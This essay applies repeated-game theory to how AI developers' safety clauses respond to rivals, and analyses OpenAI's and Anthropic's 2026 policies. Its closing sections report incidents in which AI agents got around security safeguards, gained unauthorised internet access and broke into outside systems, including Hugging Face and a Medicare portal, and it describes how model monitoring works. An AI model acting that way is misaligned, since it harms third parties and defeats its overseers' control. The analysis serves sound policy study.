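# How much forgiveness an AI developer's safeguard-matching clause can afford when rivals' conduct is hard to observe

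## What does it mean to answer a rival's safeguards in kind, and what do mistakes do to it?

A safeguard-matching clause is a term in an AI developer's safety policy that makes the developer's safeguards depend on those of its rivals. Safeguards are the precautions a developer takes around a powerful model, such as testing it for dangerous capabilities before release or protecting it against theft. They take time and money, and a developer that keeps them while a competitor drops them may lose ground. In the simplest form of the clause, the developer promises to respond in kind, keeping its safeguards as long as the rival does and lowering them if the rival lowers its own. Game theorists have studied this sort of reciprocity for decades, mostly with one small model. In that model, reciprocity supports cooperation well when each side can see what the other has done, but much less well when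 one side is sometimes wrong about the other.

### One quarter, and many quarters

In this example, two developers, A and B, each decide every quarter whether to keep their safeguards at the declared level or cut them below it, without knowing the other's decision. The points in the table show how good the quarter was for each developer, counting everything it cares about, including any concern for safety or for the other developer.

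| | B keeps | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 5 |
| **A cuts** | A 5, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which a prosecutor questions two accomplices separately and each can gain by confessing against the other. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod 1984) uses the same numbers throughout, and each payoff has a conventional letter. T, the temptation, is the 5 points a side earns for cutting safeguards while the other keeps them. R, the reward, is the 3 points each side earns when both keep them. P, the punishment, is the 1 point each earns when both cut. S, the "sucker's payoff", is the 0 points a side earns for keeping while the other cuts.

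In a single quarter, each developer earns more by cutting, whatever the other does. If B keeps, A earns 5 by cutting and 3 by keeping; if B cuts, A earns 1 by cutting and 0 by keeping. The same is true for B, so both cut and earn 1, although both could have earned 3 by keeping. Two conditions define the dilemma. The payoffs must run in the order T, R, P, S from best to worst (here 5, 3, 1, 0), and R must exceed the average of T and S (here 3 against 2.5), so that the developers cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. The two developers' payoffs need not be equal or even measured in the same units, as long as each developer's own payoffs meet both conditions.

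Repetition changes the calculation because B can respond next quarter to what A does now. The simplest rule for responding is tit-for-tat, under which a developer keeps in the first quarter and then copies its rival's last observed move. Suppose B follows this rule and A gives each quarter a fraction δ of the weight of the one before. This continuation weight is below 1 because people value later gains less and because the relationship may end. If A always keeps, it earns 3 every quarter, for a discounted total of 3/(1−δ). If A always cuts, it earns 5 in the first quarter and 1 in each later quarter, for a total of 5 + δ/(1−δ). If A alternates, starting with a cut, it earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1−δ²).

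With δ at 0.9, keeping totals 30, permanent cutting 14 and alternation about 26, so keeping is best. Permanent cutting beats keeping only when δ is below 1/2, but alternation beats it whenever δ is below 2/3. Axelrod showed that no other plan does better against tit-for-tat than the best of these three, so with these payoffs the expected response is enough to deter a cut when δ is above 2/3. The threshold changes with the payoffs, and even a high δ doesn't deter cuts if both sides know which round will be the last. Neither side can answer a cut in the final round, so both cut there. Cutting in the round before therefore can't make the final round any worse, so both cut then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

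The length of a round also matters. Writing about arms control, Axelrod argued that agreements are stable only if each side can detect the other's violations soon enough, because slow detection delays the response and makes it count for less. A developer that learns of a rival's safeguard cut a year late is in effect playing yearly rounds, even if its policy sets quarterly ones.

### Axelrod's tournaments

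The threshold shows that tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation between two players who both use it, but not that it is a good choice against a rival whose rule is unknown. No single rule is best against every opponent when the future counts for enough. Axelrod (1980), in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, therefore ran a computer tournament, recruiting mainly experts in game theory. Fourteen entrants sent programs. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program called RANDOM that chose between the two moves with equal probability. Each game lasted 200 moves, and Axelrod ran the whole tournament five times to get more stable scores.

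Two players who kept throughout would score 600 points each in such a game, and two who cut throughout would score 200 each. Tit-for-tat, which the psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted, came first with an average of 504 points and was also the shortest program in the field.

Tit-for-tat won because it brought out long runs of mutual cooperation in many different opponents. It can never finish a game ahead of the other side, because it cuts only after the other has cut. None of the top eight programs cut first before the last few moves. They scored close to 600 with one another and averaged between 472 and 504 overall, while the best of the remaining programs averaged 401. Severity did not help within the top group, where a program that answered one cut with permanent cutting finished seventh.

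For the second tournament, Axelrod sent the entrants a full analysis of the first and invited computer hobbyists to join the academics. Sixty-two entries arrived from six countries. The games now varied in length, and the programs could not know the length in advance, which removed the incentive to defect near the end. Only Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat, as he had in the first tournament, and it won again.

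Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to four properties. It is nice, meaning that it never cuts first. It is provocable, because it answers a cut at once, and forgiving, because it returns to keeping as soon as the other side does. It is also clear enough for an opponent to work out quickly that cooperation is the better choice. But tit-for-tat forgives only after it has responded, and it responds to every cut it observes. For a safeguard-matching clause, the relevant measure of forgiveness is q, the probability that a player keeps its own safeguards after judging that the rival cut. Under tit-for-tat, q is zero.

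Tit-for-tat's success in Axelrod's two tournaments may not generalise. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recovered the entries' original Fortran code and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, so the historical result was likely but not assured. A program by Otto Borufsen won about 31%. It was a more elaborate relative of tit-for-tat, with routines for escaping from mutual cutting and from alternating cuts. They also found that the original field was especially favourable to tit-for-tat, and that several lesser-known entries performed strongly in more varied fields and when moves were sometimes made in error.

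Error is the more serious problem for AI developers. In the main rounds of both tournaments, each program received a perfectly accurate record of its opponent's moves, but no developer has such a record of a competitor's internal safeguards.

### Three kinds of error

"Noise" is the general word for any error that makes observed conduct differ from intended conduct. Three kinds are relevant to a safeguard-matching clause:

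- A **false alarm** occurs when a rival kept its safeguards and the developer judges that it cut them. The probability of this, for a rival that kept, is α.
- A **missed cut** occurs when a rival cut its safeguards and the developer judges that it kept them. The probability of this, for a rival that cut, is β.
- A **slip** is a real lapse that the rival did not intend, for example a required test that a team forgot to run before a release.

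The first two are errors of observation, while a slip is an error of execution, which the observer may see correctly and still misinterpret. Much of the theoretical literature deals with errors of execution. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, treat noise as random errors in implementing a choice, and Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, define the noise level as the probability that an accident replaces the intended move with the other one. If two players simply copy what they see, either kind of error can start the same chain of events.

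### How one false alarm spreads

Suppose A and B both follow tit-for-tat and have kept their safeguards so far. In round 2, A wrongly concludes that B has cut its safeguards. Neither makes a mistake after that.

| Round | A | B | Points (A, B) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keeps | keeps | 3, 3 | Both observe correctly |
| 2 | keeps | keeps | 3, 3 | A wrongly judges that B cut |
| 3 | cuts | keeps | 5, 0 | A responds to a cut that never took place |
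| 4 | keeps | cuts | 0, 5 | B copies A's cut; A copies B's keep |
| 5 | cuts | keeps | 5, 0 | A copies B's cut; B copies A's keep |
| 6 | keeps | cuts | 0, 5 | The pattern of round 4 returns |

The alternation does not stop on its own. Each developer averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3, and in every round from the third onwards one of the two is operating below its declared safeguards. Both are following their policies, and each can say in good faith that the other started it, because A believes that B cut safeguards in round 2 and B knows that A cut them in round 3.

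A second error can make things better or worse. In round 6, A keeps and B cuts. If B then mistakes A's keep for a cut, B cuts again in round 7, while A cuts in response to B's actual cut in round 6. Both then keep cutting, for 1 point each, until another mistake occurs. If A instead happens to miss B's cut, A keeps in round 7, B copies A's keep from round 6, and full cooperation resumes.

Nearly the same thing happened in the first tournament, even without noise. One entry, JOSS, played tit-for-tat except that it cut 10% of the time after the other side had kept. In a game that Axelrod reproduced, JOSS cut unprovoked on the sixth move against tit-for-tat, and the two then took turns cutting. A second unprovoked cut on move 25 set off another echo on the moves in between, and from then on both cut every time. They finished with 236 and 241 points, when steady cooperation would have earned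 each of them 600. JOSS's cuts were deliberate, but tit-for-tat would have responded the same way to slips.

### The long run: 2.25 instead of 3

Two unlucky moves did the damage in the 200-move tournament game, but over a longer period the damage no longer depends on luck. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat performs drastically worse even when errors are arbitrarily rare. This happens because, when two tit-for-tat players meet, A's move this round copies B's move from the last round, which copied A's move from the round before, and so on back to the start. Their play therefore consists of two interwoven strands, each alternating between A and B. A strand stays at "keep" until an error turns it to "cut", and stays there until another error turns it back.

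If errors in the two directions are equally likely, each strand is at "cut" half the time in the long run, independently of the other. All four combinations of moves then occur equally often, so each player averages (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25 points. The error rate affects only how quickly the players reach this average. The following figures show each developer's expected points in the quarter after one year or five years of opportunities for error, for two developers that start from full cooperation and decide every quarter.

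| Chance of misjudging a move | After 1 year | After 5 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.96 | 2.81 | 2.25 |
| 5% | 2.80 | 2.37 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 2.62 | 2.26 | 2.25 |

So if a relationship lasts a few years, it matters a lot whether the error rate is 1% or 10%, even though both rates lead to the same outcome in the long run.

This also helps to explain why tit-for-tat still came first when Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1% chance that a player would misperceive any given choice, a result that seems at first to contradict Molander's. At that error rate, two tit-for-tat players would make their first mistake after about 50 moves on average. Over a game of 200 moves they would average about 2.46 points a move, which is well below 3 but not yet as low as the average would eventually fall. Many of the other programs were less forgiving and got out of runs of retaliation less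 often. Tit-for-tat could therefore come first in that field and still lose a good part of the benefits of cooperation, and that loss matters more than the ranking to a developer choosing a policy.

The figure of 2.25 depends on false alarms and missed cuts being equally likely. When the only errors are observation errors, a strand spends α/(α+β) of its time at "cut". If false alarms are twice as likely as missed cuts, that share is two thirds and the long-run average falls to about 1.9. If false alarms occur but missed cuts never do, both strands end up at "cut" permanently and each developer is left with 1 point. Slips also increase the time spent at "cut", because a developer can easily fall below its declared safeguards by accident but will rarely maintain them by accident when it meant to cut. Detecting cuts better without reducing false alarms would leave two strict tit-for-tat players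 worse off, because it would remove the mistakes that restore cooperation.

### Forgiveness and its price

A player that misses a rival's cut forgives it by accident, and the obvious improvement is to forgive some cuts deliberately. Suppose A and B both let an observed cut pass one time in five (q = 0.2) and misjudge 5% of moves in either direction. A strand at "cut" now has a 24% chance of returning to "keep" each round, up from 5%, and the long-run average rises from 2.25 to about 2.84. Such generosity is one of three remedies Wu and Axelrod distinguish. The second is contrition, in which a player that cut by mistake accepts the response without answering it, and the third is a strategy called Pavlov, which changes its move after a poor result.

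A rival can exploit forgiveness, because the developer cannot tell which of the cuts it overlooks were accidents. If A overlooked nine observed cuts in ten, B could cut its safeguards every quarter and average about 4.6 points, against about 3 for keeping them. In Axelrod's tournaments, a rule that retaliated only after two defections in a row would have won the first but came twenty-fourth in the second, where some contestants had written programs to exploit such patience. Axelrod concluded that a rule should forgive more where the main danger is endless mutual retaliation, and less where it is exploitation.

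Molander found that some unconditional generosity can repair the damage from noise without exposing a player to exploitation. A developer can therefore choose a policy between one so strict that a single false alarm can undo cooperation and one so lenient that a rival gains by cutting safeguards. This range extends up to the largest q at which a rival does no better by cutting, and its size depends on the payoffs, how much weight the developers give the future, and how often each is wrong about the other.

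## What do developers' clauses about rivals say today?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have published safety policies that tie some of their safeguards to what rivals do, though neither policy is tit-for-tat. OpenAI's policy lets it partly lower its safeguards if a rival has a dangerous model without comparable protection. Anthropic commits to stricter safeguards in certain situations if it has good evidence that its rivals are well behind or are being careful themselves. When evidence about rivals is missing, OpenAI therefore has to keep its full safeguards, while Anthropic doesn't have to adopt the stricter ones.

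### OpenAI may follow a rival down, but not all the way

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties safeguards to what a model can do in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model has "High" capability if it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model with High capability, and also during development for one with Critical capability.

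The clause about rivals comes under the heading "Marginal risk", meaning the risk a developer adds to what others already cause. It covers a rival that develops or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival did this.
- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
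- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), gives the same conditions but mentions only a rival's release of a system. The framework itself also covers systems that a rival has developed but not released, which are much harder to confirm anything about.

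OpenAI reasons that an unprotected system elsewhere raises the risk for everyone, so its own safeguards can prevent less of the total risk. It does not present the clause as a punishment, but a rival may still see lighter safeguards as retaliation, since they can save OpenAI a lot. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that one new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

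Read as a strategy, the clause includes forgiveness in two cases. OpenAI keeps its safeguards if it suspects a cut but cannot confirm it, and it may also keep them after confirming one, because the clause's wording is only that it "could" respond. The forgiveness probability q could therefore be anything from 0 to 1, and a rival considering a cut cannot predict the response. Any response is limited, since OpenAI's safeguards must stay above the rival's. OpenAI also announces it, so the rival knows it is a response and not a new, unprovoked cut.

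The clause contains no date or test for restoring the safeguards. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival could partly restore them if OpenAI treats it as a continuing duty, because OpenAI would then have to strengthen its safeguards as the rival improved its own. But the rival would have to improve first, and nothing in the clause requires OpenAI to return to its original level.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework containing this clause. Constantin reports that the company no longer considered the framework suited to the systems it was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still classified the company's new model under the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes the company's safety process from training to deployment but is not a new edition of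 the framework. No rewritten version appears to have come out by early December, so it is unknown whether the clause will survive.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that older frameworks focused on deploying finished models and that attention now had to shift to how developers build and test them, according to the Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. OpenAI already writes a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are under control, before training runs that it expects to raise a model's capabilities substantially. If more safeguards apply during development, developers will see less of their rivals' safeguards from outside, and rigorous confirmation will become harder.

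### Anthropic commits to more when it has evidence about its rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ greatly for the most powerful systems. Anthropic recommends that any developer of a model able to automate AI research make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, close logging of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and published risk reports with outside review. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide standard alone.

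Appendix A of the policy lists three situations in which Anthropic does commit to more. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably in part because of such automation. The table compares the three commitments with OpenAI's clause.

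| Clause | What the developer must establish | What it then does | If the evidence is unclear | When this ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: marginal risk | Rigorous confirmation that a rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards, but not to the rival's level | Safeguards stay where they are | Not stated |
| Anthropic: in the lead | It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delays if necessary | No commitment under this clause | When Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
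| Anthropic: competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that all competitors that have, or will soon have, such a model can make that argument | Matches or exceeds their overall risk reduction, and delays if necessary | No commitment under this clause | Not stated |
| Anthropic: general upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Makes a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | No commitment under this clause | Not stated |

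Only the commitment to match safe competitors resembles the cooperative half of tit-for-tat. Anthropic's commitment for when it leads depends on the size of its lead, regardless of its rivals' safeguards. That commitment is also easier to end than to trigger, because it applies only when Anthropic has clear evidence of its lead but lapses as soon as the company stops believing the lead is significant.

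The three situations leave a large gap. If a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, or safeguards that outsiders cannot assess, Anthropic is neither safely in the lead nor surrounded by safe competitors. It may still have to try to adopt a better practice it sees elsewhere, but Appendix A does not require it to delay anything.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt?

In the terms of the simple model, OpenAI asks for strong proof that a rival has cut its safeguards. This makes false alarms rare (a low α) but lets more real cuts pass (a high β). Anthropic's matching commitment instead requires strong proof that rivals have kept their safeguards, so false alarms are more common and fewer real cuts pass. Under this commitment, a rival that has excellent safeguards but cannot demonstrate them counts the same as a rival that has none.

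The requirement covers every relevant competitor, which makes the problem worse. Suppose four rivals have highly capable models and strong safeguards, and Anthropic has an independent 90% chance of obtaining strong evidence of each rival's safeguards. The commitment would then apply only about 66% of the time. If the chance were 80% for each rival, it would apply about 41% of the time. A single secretive company could keep the commitment from ever taking effect.

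As the two clauses are worded, uncertainty about rivals preserves OpenAI's safeguards and switches off Anthropic's matching commitment. Anthropic's own plan remains in force, however, so the company loses an additional obligation but keeps its existing protections. Anthropic also acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the situations applies and will then have to use its best judgement. That leaves it free to treat a rival as safe on weaker evidence, although it doesn't promise to.

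Anthropic reserves the right to be more cautious in any case. It says in Appendix A that it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment in situations that the three commitments do not cover. Anthropic clarified this in April 2026, about five weeks after introducing the current form of the policy. The statement gives rivals little to rely on because it contains no trigger or duty, but it does mean that Anthropic won't necessarily go ahead when the clause is inactive.

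OpenAI's safeguards are more exposed to mistakes about rivals than the marginal-risk clause suggests. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards for each deployment are sufficient. Under the framework, the group considers, among other things, the risk that other developers' models already pose, including "any public evidence" of the safeguards on them. This review does not require rigorous confirmation. If the group wrongly believed that a competitor's model was poorly protected, it might accept weaker safeguards on OpenAI's next model without anyone invoking the clause.

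Anthropic has a comparable route, with more procedure. It may find that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk and still justify going ahead, partly on the grounds that other developers' systems would pose that risk anyway. It must then publish what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must both approve the report. The policy sets no standard of evidence for the comparison. Both companies apply strict tests to their formal clauses but can make looser judgements about rivals in ordinary risk assessment.

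There is no public sign that either company has ever used its clause. This is evidence that OpenAI has not, because its clause requires a public acknowledgement. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, because Appendix A does not require the company to announce that one of the three situations has arisen.

### Do the clauses invite a race to the bottom?

The worry about any clause of this kind is that each developer will treat the other's lower standard as permission to lower its own. Both companies say in their policies that they want to avoid a "race to the bottom". OpenAI's clause guards against one by requiring it to stay more protective than the rival, and this works between two developers with the same clause if each observes the other correctly. Suppose that safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100 and that B, for its own reasons, drops from 80 to 40. A may then go down to just above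 40. B cannot use the same clause to go lower, because A is still above it, so the decline stops near the level of the less careful developer.

Errors in judging a rival's safeguards can restart the decline. Suppose instead that both developers are at 80, that each underestimates the other by 10 points and treats a 10-point gap as a lack of comparable safeguards, and that each aims to stay 2 points above what it sees. A sees B at 70 and moves to 72. B sees A at 62 and moves to 64. A then sees B at 54 and moves to 56, and the decline continues, with both sincerely claiming to be the more careful one. A margin larger than the error would prevent this. If A aimed to stay 12 points above what it saw, its target would be 82, so it would have no room to go below 80. The framework does not specify a margin. It relies on rigorous confirmation to keep the error small, and on publicity, which at least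 gives the rival a chance to object.

Some critics doubt that the commitments are firm enough for such details to matter. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds the 2025 version better organised than its predecessor, but says its sections on safeguards generally don't specify how much assurance OpenAI needs. It therefore concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection also applies to the marginal-risk clause, since OpenAI itself decides what counts as comparable, confirmed, and a meaningful increase in risk.

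The dispute over Anthropic's policy concerns the February 2026 version, which dropped the commitment in earlier versions to reduce the risk from the company's own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic explains that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. In repeated-game terms, Anthropic loosened its commitment in anticipation of rivals' cuts, before it had observed any that would have forced the choice. Loosening a promise about future safeguards is not the same as lowering present ones, but a rival reading the policy could reasonably expect less restraint from Anthropic than before.

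Anthropic replies to the race-to-the-bottom charge that commitments tied to competitors can also raise safeguards. If other developers prioritize safety and invest in demonstrating it in a form that outsiders can check, Anthropic is bound to match them, and each developer has a reason to make its safeguards visible. This is a good argument, but it depends on rivals taking a costly first step, and the previous calculation shows how easily one of them could undermine that effort for the rest.

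This stems from a disagreement about whether having a careful company at the front helps at all. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) makes Anthropic's case with illustrative numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic gets there first and only 60% when someone else does, stopping alone lowers the odds of a good outcome. Any developer could make the same argument about itself, and if they all did, none would stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, questions the premise, arguing that by competing at the front to set an example, Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices far from adequate.

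Anthropic would prefer everyone to slow down together. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) quotes the company's June 2026 statement that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. According to Fudan University's summary of what appears to be the same article, a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less, so leading laboratories in several countries would have to stop at the same time, under the same conditions, and with effective verification.

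Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating, whereas a developer that will pause only once others have verifiably paused starts by continuing development. Two such developers would wait for each other indefinitely, so the proposal needs a synchronised start. The blog post also suggests that self-interest may be a motive, since a pause would suit a company whose revenue kept coming in while its competitors stood still.

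### Restraint without knowing what rivals do

In November 2026, the companies were more cautious than their clauses required. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and of security for the model's weights, the files that contain what the model has learned. He calls six weeks a very substantial delay when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

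None of the three commitments in Appendix A explains this delay well. If American companies are only months apart, Anthropic can hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up, and Amodei did not say that the company's rivals had shown they were safe. It seems more likely that Anthropic used its discretion to pause in cases the commitments don't cover. Rivals also could not easily verify the delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking such a public statement would be risky because an employee could expose it.

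OpenAI had made a comparable decision in September, when, according to Lotz, it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, returned to that decision in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and presents it as an example of the safety decisions it has to make without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. In an interview covered by BusinessToday's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Altman again called for shared standards, arguing that the companies understand too little of one another's development practices.

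That admission is awkward for OpenAI, whose clause depends on rigorous confirmation of what a rival has done. If OpenAI cannot tell whether its closest competitors' standards are comparable to its own, it will seldom be able to use the clause honestly, and it will not respond to most real cuts in their safeguards. The pauses also show that neither company treats uncertainty about its rivals as enough reason to continue. But two decisions in one autumn, one of them after a security failure, are weak evidence of how either company would behave if a rival were visibly pulling ahead.

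OpenAI proposes that developers rely less on judging each other's safeguards and more on common limits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests basing these limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Developers would commit not to cross a first limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read the reasoning that a model writes out. All developers would face the same rule, so none would have to decide whether another's safeguards were good enough to match.

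They would still have to establish who had crossed the limit. Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories use different training data and test sets, which makes their scores hard to compare, and that perplexity misses gains from later techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second weakness is serious. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that OpenAI's own figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable. The published scores come from tests on OpenAI's internal code, and according to InfoCom, outsiders cannot verify them. Altman and Brockman's essay also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

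## How could one developer misjudge another's safeguards?

Both shared limits and matching clauses require one developer to know what another has done. Most of that knowledge comes from documents the other developer wrote about itself. A rival can mistake a change in those documents for a change in safeguards, or miss a real change that the documents leave out. Several developers also had unintended lapses in 2026, and outsiders learned of some only months later.

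### When a careful developer seems to have cut

Anthropic promises a Risk Report, an overall assessment of its models' dangers and safeguards, every three to six months. Suppose a rival reviews the evidence on Anthropic every quarter and treats the lack of a new report as a sign that Anthropic has cut its safeguards. If the reports came six months apart, the rival would raise a false alarm every second quarter even though Anthropic was on schedule. A missed deadline is better evidence of trouble, but the safeguards may still be in place even if the report is late.

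A change in testing methods can be just as misleading. In October 2024, Anthropic began allowing six months' worth of improvement after training between full assessments of a model, up from three. To an outsider, this could look like half as much testing. Anthropic explained that the shorter cycle had led its teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly. In July 2026, it stopped giving the complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised them to at least 200 employees instead. Fewer people can now object to what a report leaves out, but the most sensitive information is also less likely to leak. Observers may disagree about whether this is a cut, depending on which safeguard they care about.

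Redactions also make it harder for a rival to judge a developer's safeguards. Anthropic may remove passages from a public report to comply with the law, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or to keep dangerous information from people who would misuse it. It discloses each redaction but expects that the reasons it gives will often be very general. A full account of how a company protects its models from theft would help a thief, so the passages a rival most needs are among the most likely to be missing.

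Even specialists can change their minds about a safety policy. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund reported that their first reaction was rather negative but that closer study made them more positive. They concluded that Anthropic had weakened its commitments on future security but had not lowered any safeguard already in place. A competitor that would save money by concluding that a rival had cut its safeguards has less reason to read the policy a second time.

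### Why real cuts are hard to see

Anyone with access to a released model can test some of its safeguards, for example by checking whether it refuses to help make a weapon. Outsiders cannot test a model that only the developer's staff use. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover an internal model only if Anthropic determines that it could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. For other internal models, a rival depends on the developer's judgment of what is dangerous enough to report.

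Temporary lapses can also go unreported for months. Anthropic commits to reporting noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, generally in its next Risk Report. Each report describes the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. A departure that began just after that date could therefore go unreported for about seven months without any breach of the policy.

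Monitoring leaves few outward traces. In August 2026, OpenAI described a new system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity (Maundrill, 2026, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*). By November, the company said that it monitored all activity by its most capable research models and could stop their output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*). These claims are specific, but a rival has little means of checking them, because OpenAI's products would work as before if it switched the monitoring off for three months to save computing power.

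Rivals may already have missed this kind of gap in OpenAI's safeguards. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). If the agents had stayed inside their test environment, the gap might never have become public.

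The security of a model's weights is probably even harder to judge. Weak security has no visible effect until someone steals the weights, and if the thief is skilled, even the developer may not notice the theft.

### The accidents of 2026

Three incidents show how an unintended lapse arises and how slowly the news of it can travel.

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI said that its models had taken actions it did not intend and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises government documents showing that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions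 of past agent runs. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, at an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff first noticed the email almost 36 hours later.

Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during hacking exercises that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, for leaving internet access open. The earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and had identified all three by the next day.

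Irregular also ran the May test in which Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies. Google detected the incidents in July but did not confirm them publicly until 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*.

The last column of the table compares each delay with the typical time a model stays in the lead, which is roughly seven weeks. This is the median for models that have reached the top of the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

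| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Public knew | Delay until public | Delay ÷ seven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 23 September | 97 days | 2.0 |
| Anthropic, misconfigured tests | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July | 91–120 days | 1.9–2.4 |
| Google, Gemini test | May | July | 18 September | 110–140 days | 2.2–2.9 |

The ranges are wide because Anthropic and Google gave only the month of the first incident. In each case, the leading developer could have changed about twice before rivals could read about the lapse.

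The delays had different causes. Anthropic published within a week of finding its incidents, so nearly all of its delay came from not noticing them. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach at least six weeks before the public did, and Google knew about its incidents at least seven weeks before. Better monitoring would shorten the time it takes to notice an incident, but only earlier disclosure would shorten the wait after that.

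Whether all of these were accidents is also debatable. Nobody at the companies appears to have wanted a break-in, but one can result from a decision to spend too little on prevention. Anthropic accepts that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. California, which is suing OpenAI, accuses it of poor security practices. OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. A rival that sees such a breach correctly may still not know whether to treat it as an accident or as the result of cutting back on safeguards.

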